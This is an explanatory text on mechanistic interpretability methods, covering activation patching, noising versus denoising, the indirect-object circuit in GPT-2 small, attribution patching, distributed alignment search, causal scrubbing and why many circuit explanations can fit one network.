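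Setting a component's activation to zero would also find the components that carry an effect, but it wouldn't separate the different things each component does. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is a milder version of the same test.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several metrics, and trust the logit difference most. Components contribute additively to logits, so an increase of 2 in a logit means the same thing in any run, but it can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is worse, because it misses any contribution too small to change the top answer. The logit difference can mislead when the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model then moves the difference towards zero, which looks like a partial recovery unless the two logits are checked separately.

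A patching experiment also needs controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models pick up a rule from examples in the prompt, uses two controls. The first patches the same attention heads with activations from a prompt that has the same rule but different random tokens. The second patches the same number of randomly chosen heads outside the proposed circuit. The intended patch has to restore more of the behaviour than either control.

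### Noising and denoising

Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, while denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns. People often describe noising as testing whether a component is necessary and denoising as testing whether it is sufficient.

The two can give opposite answers. Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and later layers combine them:

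| How later layers combine A and B | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $\min(1, A+B)$ | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |
| Both are needed: $A \times B$ | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |

Noising misses components that have a substitute, and denoising misses components that only work together. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could wrongly conclude that a component does nothing.

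A "sufficient" component may also depend on earlier ones, because its clean activation already includes the results of their computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, although the neuron could not have produced that activation without the head. Noising finds the neuron, the head and both words.

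### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known use of patching is a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that the model scores the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A circuit is a set of components that carries out a behaviour, together with the connections between them.

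For corrupted inputs, they used the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. They worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes. For example, it can change what a head adds directly to the logits while other heads still receive the original signal. This separates a head that writes the answer from one that affects the answer through other heads. After finding the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that influence those, and so on.

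The circuit works roughly as follows:

- Nine heads (duplicate token, induction and previous token heads) detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and signal where.
- Four S-inhibition heads bring this signal to the last position, where it reduces the attention that later heads pay to "John".
- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
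- Two negative name mover heads lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Eight backup name mover heads can help to produce the answer when the name movers are missing.

Besides patching, Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names in general. They fed name vectors through the heads' weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five tokens. It did over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But they mostly left the feed-forward layers out of the analysis, and removing every feed-forward layer after the first stops the model from doing the task.

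The researchers found the backup heads by accident. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They suspect that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

### Splitting a noising score into two effects

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain the gap between noising and denoising with a calculation from the statistics of causal pathways. Let $a$ be the clean input and $a'$ the corrupted one, and let $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ be a component's activations on them. Four runs are possible:

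| Run | Input | Component's activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $a$ | $M(a)$ | $Y(a)$ |
| Corrupted | $a'$ | $M(a')$ | $Y(a')$ |
| Noising | $a$ | $M(a')$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ |
| Denoising | $a'$ | $M(a)$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ |

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

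The difference between them is the interaction (INT), which takes all four runs:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

It follows that $\text{NIE} = \text{PIE} + \text{INT}$. PIE is the effect that reaches the output through the component alone, while everything that bypasses it stays at its corrupted value. INT is the extra effect, positive or negative, that depends on the rest of the network also receiving the clean input. If either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce the output, A has a PIE of 1, an INT of −1 and an NIE of 0. If both are necessary, A has a PIE of 0, an INT of +1 and an NIE of 1.

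Interaction arises because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine this information with the component's output in nonlinear ways. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

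where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is zero if the later layers are linear in that region, and tends to be small if the two inputs are very similar.

They measured these effects on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The most important name mover, L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0), shows how much the interaction can matter. Putting its clean output into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575 on average, more than any other head. Putting its corrupted output into the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. The interaction is therefore

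$$0.294 - 2.575 = -2.281$$

and the head falls from 1st place by PIE to 12th by NIE. Here are the values for some other heads in the circuit:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
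| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

By noising alone, L9H6 looks like one of the most harmful heads in the model, although it copies the correct name to the output.

Ranking by PIE instead misses heads that support the name movers. Suppose the clean sentence is about Mary and John and the corrupted one is about three other people. A name mover's clean output contains the name "Mary", so it raises the score of "Mary" even when patched into the corrupted run. The clean output of L5H5 mostly contains information about where the repeated name is. The corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to attend to, so this information can't favour one name over the other.

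Describing PIE as the effect of the component "alone" also depends on which input is the baseline. Swapping the clean and corrupted inputs swaps NIE and PIE and reverses their signs. PIE is the component's effect in the corrupted context and NIE is its effect in the clean context, so both depend on context. Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect matches PIE as defined here.

### How far the rankings disagree

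Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads by NIE and by PIE on several tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a number above 32. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
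| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

They also tested Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They attribute the high correlations to similar inputs, which fits their formula for INT, but symmetry may also contribute. If a test set contains "keys" patched with "key" as often as the reverse, and the metric always favours the clean answer, then each pair's NIE is the reversed pair's PIE. The average NIE and PIE would then be equal even if the interactions in individual runs were large.

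The low correlations are harder to explain away, and they mean a published list of important heads may depend heavily on the direction of patching. Artificial benchmarks may hide this problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers built with Tracr, a program that sets a model's weights so that it carries out a known algorithm. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was practically zero.

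### Removing several heads at once

Scores for single heads don't add up to the effect of removing them together. For heads A and B, the cost of removing both is

$$\text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{cross-interaction}$$

and larger groups have an additional term for every subset of two or more heads. The induction head L5H5 and the S-inhibition head L8H6 have NIEs of 1.082 and 1.214, but removing both costs 0.503 less than the sum. L8H6 passes on information from L5H5, so removing one leaves less for the other to do.

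The most surprising result was that replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing those of all 144 heads. The logit difference fell by 4.75 on average when only the circuit's heads were replaced, and by 3.68 when every head was. Replacing every head did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the gap between the averages doesn't come from a few extreme pairs.

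The other 118 heads account for the difference. Removing them while the circuit was intact lowered the logit difference by 1.44, but removing them after the circuit was gone raised it by 1.08. They help the model when the circuit is working and push it towards the wrong name when it isn't, so a single score for these heads would describe only one of those situations.

Backup heads are a problem for the same reason. A single-head test leaves the name movers in place, so it can't show what another head would do without them. L10H2 has an NIE of 0.05 in the intact model, but 0.31 once the name movers are removed. L11H2 changes from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

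A negative INT is not enough to identify a backup. Wang and colleagues described four backup heads that behave like name movers, and all four have negative INT. But for three of them (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), removing the name movers changed the head's NIE by at most 0.02. These three heads behave like name movers but don't compensate for their loss, at least with these replacement activations. Wang and colleagues used average activations and chose backup heads by their direct effect on the logits, so both studies could be right.

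Compensation also makes the original component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed, so the removal revealed only about 30% of its contribution. Feed-forward layers can also compensate for each other. On the greater-than task, removing one early layer of GPT-2 small reduced performance by 0.374 and removing another reduced it by 0.517, but removing both reduced it by 1.107, more than the two separate reductions combined (0.891).

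Testing every combination would find all of these cases, but 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and $2^{144}$ subsets. Wang and colleagues made the search manageable by grouping heads with similar roles and removing whole groups. This requires already having a good idea what the heads do.

### Circuit discovery and faithfulness

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes how to find a circuit by hand. A researcher chooses a behaviour that the model performs well, decides what counts as a component and a connection, intervenes to find the important ones, works out what each does, and evaluates the result. The middle steps usually take several rounds.

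Automated circuit discovery uses a rule to do most of the searching. One method, ACDC, works backwards from the output and replaces the signal along one connection at a time with its corrupted value. If the output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. Faster methods score every component or connection once and keep the ones with the highest scores.

Redundancy affects these rules differently. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC deletes the first one it tests because the second still works, then keeps the second because it has become necessary. A method that scores each connection by noising it in the intact model gives both a score of zero and may drop both, even though the model needs one of them.

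Researchers usually test a finished circuit's faithfulness by replacing all activations outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, falling 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56.

A high faithfulness score doesn't mean that the circuit is complete. If a model has two identical circuits and either is enough, each one alone is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed two more tests:

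- Completeness: removing any set of heads from the circuit should have the same result as removing it from the full model. If the full model does much better, it contains a substitute that the circuit lacks.
- Minimality: every head in the circuit should matter after the removal of some set of other heads.

They compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup and negative heads, among others. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The larger circuit passed those tests, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. This carefully studied circuit is therefore still missing something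 important.

Negative heads make high scores especially hard to interpret, because a circuit that leaves them out can appear to recover all of the behaviour with only half of the helpful components. One remedy is to compare the full distributions of predicted tokens, which penalises changes in either direction. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this also measures a lot of variation unrelated to the task.

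Faithfulness measures the effect of noising every component outside the circuit at once, so it includes all the interactions among those components. It also depends on which activations replace the original ones. For the same 26 heads, Wang and colleagues measured a loss of 0.46 using average activations, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a loss of 1.44 using activations from individual corrupted prompts. The two studies also differed in which token positions they patched. A faithfulness score is therefore close to meaningless unless the replacement method is reported with it.

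### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every pair of inputs, which becomes expensive when the components are individual neurons. Attribution patching, the version of gradient times input for activations, estimates all of the effects from one gradient calculation. If $\delta$ is the replacement activation minus the original, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla Y \cdot \delta$$

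where $\nabla Y$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the component's activation. Taking the gradient on the clean run approximates noising, and taking it on the corrupted run approximates denoising, so the choice between NIE and PIE remains.

Attribution patching assumes that the slope stays constant between the original activation and the replacement. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error comes from nonlinearity downstream of the component, not within it. Curvature measured across the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching underestimated the effect of L4H11, a head in the indirect-object circuit, by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching.

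Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla Y \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\, \delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the component's activation. An additional backward pass computes $H\delta$ without writing out the whole matrix. Suppose $Y = x^2$ and a patch changes $x$ from 3 to 1. The true effect is −8. The slope at 3 is 6, so attribution patching predicts $6 \times (-2) = -12$. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 4 = 4$ and gives exactly −8.

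The correction doesn't fix saturation, because the second derivative is also 0 where the function is flat. Splitting the change into steps helps. Suppose $Y = \min(1, x)$ and a patch changes $x$ from 2 to 0, so the true effect is −1. With five steps, the starting points are 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and the slope is 1 at the last two, so the estimate is −0.8.

Zhang and Wang tested both versions on the five heads with the largest true effects. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

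| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The five-step correction works very well on some tasks and barely helps on others. A one-step correction more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M, where the patch changed the activations too much for a single Taylor expansion to be accurate.

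Zhang and Wang suggest applying the correction only to components with a poor reliability score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. But computing this score already requires the correction. The correction also takes at least one additional backward pass for each head, while exact patching takes one forward pass and has no error. For a short list of important heads, exact patching seems better.

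*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers and a colleague, does use exact patches. They found that on a single prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the components they haven't measured. They use the rest of the budget to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the entire budget on the largest estimates.

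Errors also tend to recur across prompts for the same task, so exact patches on a few prompts can correct a component's average over many others. On factual completion, this correction reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate scores for single components don't imply a faithful circuit. Even perfect estimates of the natural indirect effect (NIE) would leave out cross-interactions between components.

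### The claim that a patch supports

Like the estimand $\tau$ for verb agreement, a patching result is specific to the inputs, the metric and the replacement. For L9H9, the evidence supports the claim that, on 1,000 indirect-object prompts, replacing this head's output with its output on a prompt with unrelated names lowers the logit difference between the two names by 0.29 on average. Denoising gives a value of 2.58, which supports a separate claim. Neither result is enough to show that L9H9 is responsible for the answer.

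When the corrupted prompts swap the two names instead of introducing new ones, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 by NIE, though L5H5 ranks 2nd when the names are new. An average can also hide large variation. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts was larger than the average effect, and the circuit that a method finds can vary with the sample of prompts.

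Joshi and colleagues point out that the same limits apply to whole circuits. When we patch a single direction within an activation, we also have to ask whether the patch works through a pathway that the model normally uses.

We also can't tell where a model stores an ability just by finding an important activation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Patching* that a component may only collect or amplify signals from earlier ones. They copied the weights of one head or neuron at a time from a model trained to follow instructions into its base model. Keeping the input the same, they measured how much this restored an internal signal associated with following instructions. The weights that restored it tended to be in early layers, while heads in the middle layers mostly gathered the signal and passed it on.

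A circuit can suggest what will happen on new inputs. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary, the correct answer, a second time, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead brought the rate down to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. But in the prompts that repeated both names, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences didn't contain. Wang and colleagues say that their analysis of the circuit doesn't cover this behaviour.

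## Testing a proposed algorithm, and why several can pass

Patching can find the components that carry an effect, but it doesn't show what they compute. To test that, a researcher proposes a small algorithm that might explain the network, runs matching interventions on both, and compares the results. If every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

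### Interchange interventions

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$. The proposed algorithm adds $i$ and $j$ first, then adds $k$:

$$S = i + j, \qquad \text{output} = S + k$$

The researcher also has to propose an alignment, which assigns each variable in the algorithm to a place in the network. Here, the proposed alignment assigns $S$ to a group of neurons $L$.

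An interchange intervention takes a variable's value on one input, the source, and puts it into a run on another input, the base. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). On the source, $S$ is 9, and putting 9 into the algorithm's run on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then uses activation patching to copy the activation of $L$ on the source into the network's run on the base, and checks whether the output is exactly the predicted 12.

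The useless unit in the earlier addition network fails this test, even though a probe can read $i + j$ from it perfectly.

But a single match is weak evidence. In this pair, each number in the source is 3 higher than in the base, so swapping in the sum of any two numbers raises the output by 6. The network would therefore also produce 12 if $L$ held $j + k$ or $i + k$. With (4, 0, 9) as the source, the outputs would differ: 7 for $i + j$, 10 for $j + k$ and 15 for $i + k$.

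Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

$P$ is the set of base-source pairs $(b, s)$. $N_{L \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ with $L$ set to its activation on source $s$, and $A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ with $S$ set to its value on $s$.

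A wrong alignment can score well above zero. If the numbers range from 0 to 9, the useless unit has an IIA of 6.7%, because the base and source sometimes have the same value of $i + j$. For a variable with two equally common values, half the swaps leave it unchanged, so an IIA of 50% may not be evidence that the alignment is right.

The full definition of causal abstraction requires more than a high IIA. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from earlier work by Beckers and Halpern. Each variable in the algorithm gets its own non-overlapping group of neurons and a rule that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. IIA compares only the final outputs, so it doesn't check the intermediate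 values. Geiger (2025) uses causal abstraction to describe most of the methods covered so far, including activation patching, concept erasure, sparse autoencoders and steering.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on two networks that judge the logical relation between sentences. The procedure that labelled the data combines the relations between matching words into relations between phrases, and then between whole sentences. BERT, which got 88.5% of the test examples right, partly matched the structure of this procedure. An LSTM that got 46.3% right didn't match it at all.

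Failing to find a match is a less reliable result than finding one. The Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers who test the wrong alignments may miss structure that is there.

### Learning which directions to swap

The network may not keep a variable in its own neurons. Suppose that $S = i + j$ and the network has two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.8\,S + 0.6\,k, \qquad h_2 = 0.6\,S - 0.8\,k, \qquad \text{output} = 1.4\,h_1 - 0.2\,h_2$$

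The output equals $S + k$ on every input. The two neurons hold (4.2, −0.6) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (10.8, 0.6) on the source input (4, 5, 6). Replacing the base's $S$ with the source's should give 9 + 3 = 12. Copying the first neuron's value from the source gives 15.24 and copying the second's gives 5.76, so neither matches the prediction. But the component of the neuron vector along the direction (0.8, 0.6) is exactly $S$. Changing that component from 3 to 9 moves the base vector to (9, 3), and the output is 12.

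Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the swap is

$$h' = h_b + UU^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source. The procedure is:

1. Choose a layer, a position and the number of directions in $U$.
2. Use the algorithm to work out the correct output for many swaps.
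3. Run the same swaps in the network, and adjust $U$ to make those outputs more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Measure the IIA on new pairs.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, reports perfect alignments in two experiments, one on whether two things are equal and one on whether one word entails another. In the entailment experiment, the directions that carried the relation consisted of smaller parts that encoded the identities of the words. A perfect score for "the network represents entailment" therefore did not rule out a more detailed and rather different description.

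Researchers used to search manually for the number of directions to use. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns this number during training. The map can also be nonlinear. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any invertible function, which rearranges the activation into one part for each variable and another for everything irrelevant.

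DAS looks for whatever makes the test succeed, so it can also find directions that work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes one part of the network and checks for a predicted change in the output. Causal scrubbing changes nearly everything, but only in ways that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, gives two rules for replacing activations:

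- If the hypothesis treats an activation as irrelevant, replace it with the one from a random input.
- If the activation is supposed to represent a variable, replace it with the one from a random input on which that variable has the same value.

In the addition network, $S$ is 3 on the input (1, 2, 3). The activation of $L$ can therefore come from (0, 3, 8), where $S$ is also 3, and the activation that carries $k$ can come from (7, 7, 3), where $k$ is also 3. The output should still be 6.

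The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, applying the same rules to each component's inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that this intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed circuit. One run can combine activations from dozens of different inputs to the network.

Redwood Research tested this on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. They scored each hypothesis by how much of the model's performance remained, where 0% is its performance on shuffled labels. The basic hypothesis was that two heads check whether the sequence starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of open and close parentheses, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Adding details about how the two heads get their information gave a score of 88%. Adding details about the third head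 instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%.

In a common account, induction heads continue repeated text by predicting B after A if "A B" occurred earlier. When tested on a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the model's performance. Revising the account in several ways, such as letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised the score to 86%. Researchers can therefore respond to a low score by refining the account.

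Causal scrubbing has several limits:

- It treats each path through the network separately, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls it impractical for complicated hypotheses because the number of paths grows exponentially. A transformer with 12 layers has $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, paths even if each attention layer and each feed-forward layer counts as one component.
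- It needs other inputs with exactly the same value of the variable, and the dataset may not contain any.
- It can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.
- A vague hypothesis can pass easily. If every detail of the input is supposed to matter, the rules allow no replacements and the score is 100%.
- As with faithfulness scores for circuits, leaving out negative heads can inflate the result.

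*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) shows how demanding causal scrubbing is. The researchers trained models with mostly zero weights to make their circuits easier to understand, but even these circuits didn't fully pass. The researchers instead relied on replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages.

| Test | What the researcher has to choose | Main cost |
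|---|---|---|
| Interchange interventions | An algorithm and a place for each variable | Searching through possible places |
| Distributed alignment search | An algorithm, a layer, a position, a number of directions and a type of map | Training a map for each place |
| Causal scrubbing | A hypothesis about the whole computation and a dataset | Running many paths separately |

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

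Each of these tests can reject a wrong algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a fixed standard narrows the candidates to a single explanation. They used networks small enough that they could check all or nearly all of the possibilities.

Their main task was XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

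- Starting from circuits, they ran each possible part of the network on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then listed all the ways to label the neurons in each circuit with logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the activations.
- Starting from algorithms, they wrote down formulas for XOR, tried to place each formula's intermediate steps on groups of neurons, and kept the placements with an IIA of 100%.

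In one network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. Each had an average of 536 consistent labellings, for a total of 45,543. The researchers tried only two formulas on this network, but found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each formula.

They then trained many networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that used more than 70% of the network. Under 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

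Méloux and colleagues found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 circuits that worked in its last few layers alone.

The counts make the explanations look more varied than they are. For another XOR network, the paper lists every formula that passed. There were four, out of 56 candidates, with 12 placements between them. Two of the four are:

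$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big)$$

In words, these are "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none". They always agree, and their placements use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. The other two formulas are related in the same way. This network therefore seems better described as having two algorithms, each with several possible locations, than as having four incompatible ones.

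The labelled circuits in the same network show another reason the counts are large. In one circuit with 24 labellings, half treat one neuron as computing "not both" and half treat it as computing "neither". The neuron's activation falls as more inputs are switched on, so a cut-off at 0.23 makes it "not both" and a cut-off at 0.69 makes it "neither". Both labels fit the activations, so consistent labelling leaves the choice open. Interventions settled it, because in all 12 placements that passed the interchange test, the neuron stands for "both" or its opposite, "not both".

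Still, none of this narrows the possible explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers routinely write about "the circuit" for a behaviour, but their results show that implying there is only one requires separate evidence.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues found a more basic problem with DAS. They proved, under a few assumptions, that if the map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task.

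A swap often creates a combination of values that no real input produces. A flexible enough map can send each of these combinations to whichever activation makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs form a countable list, as all finite texts do
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so the activations always reveal which input the network received
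- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable its own
- the network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They prove that the assumption about distinct activations almost certainly holds for untrained transformers if rounding is ignored, but they accept that some networks will violate this assumption or the one about outputs.

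The theorem only shows that a suitable map exists, so they also tried to learn such maps. In one task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons received four vectors and had to decide whether the first pair was equal if and only if the second pair was. With linear maps, algorithms that computed the two equalities separately scored much lower in the third layer, which suggested that the network had already combined them. With non-linear maps, the same algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer. On untrained networks, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

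An algorithm that simply copied the first vector fit poorly with every type of map, staying at around 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect their non-linear maps were too small to fit it, because the network's activations do seem to contain the vector.

They then used the indirect-object task with Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, and uses this to choose the answer. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The maps also aligned it, though less well, with trained versions of the two smallest models, which can't do the task.

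This is strong evidence that a high IIA can come from the map instead of the model. A map with eight layers is itself a neural network and can learn much of the task from the training pairs. The same worry applies to complex probes, but many researchers had expected interventions to avoid it.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is not enough for mechanistic interpretability without an assumption about how networks encode information. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no principled way to do so.

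### Too little evidence and too many mechanisms

There are very different reasons why several explanations can pass, and one is a lack of evidence. In the addition example, we couldn't tell from the source (4, 5, 6) whether $L$ held $i + j$, $j + k$ or $i + k$. Only one was true, and a better source would reveal which.

Now suppose that a network stores the sum twice:

$$a = i + j, \qquad b = i + j, \qquad \text{output} = \max(a, b) + k$$

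If the numbers are never negative, either copy is enough, so there are two perfect circuits, one with $a$ and one with $b$. More evidence will never eliminate either of them, because both exist. Each circuit is therefore sufficient, but it is false to call either one "the mechanism".

Interchange interventions can expose the duplicate. Copying $a$ from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives the predicted 12, because the new value is larger than $b$. When $a$ is copied in the opposite direction, the algorithm predicts 1 + 2 + 6 = 9, but the network still outputs 15 because $b$ is unchanged. Copying both units gives the predicted output in both directions. The evidence supports a single explanation, that the network stores the sum in two places.

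To find out which case applies, one can look for an experiment where the explanations predict different results. If the result matches only one prediction, the earlier evidence was too weak to tell the explanations apart. If the behaviour remains when either mechanism is removed but breaks when both are, the network is redundant. If no possible experiment distinguishes the explanations, they may describe the same computation in different words, as the pairs of XOR formulas do.

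Méloux and colleagues seem to mix all of these cases in their totals. They count two explanations as incompatible if the explanations place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. That is correct if each explanation is supposed to give the only location, but a redundant network can run the algorithm in several places. The researchers also couldn't have resolved the ambiguity with more data. Without noise, XOR has only four inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source, and the search already used all of them. Only a different kind of intervention could help, such as swapping several variables at once.

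### Ways to respond

One response is to restrict the maps to linear ones. Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and their results give some support for using them. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy, while the eight-layer map scored almost perfectly from the start. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. Linear maps also miss any variable that the network encodes non-linearly.

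Testing on new material seems like a better safeguard, because it doesn't require an assumption about linearity. The non-linear maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that weren't in the training pairs. A map that captured how the model represents the order of names should have worked for other names too.

Restricting the maps doesn't address Méloux and colleagues' results, because their alignments already used very simple maps that assigned each variable to a set of neurons. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help much either. They found that it didn't single out one explanation, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

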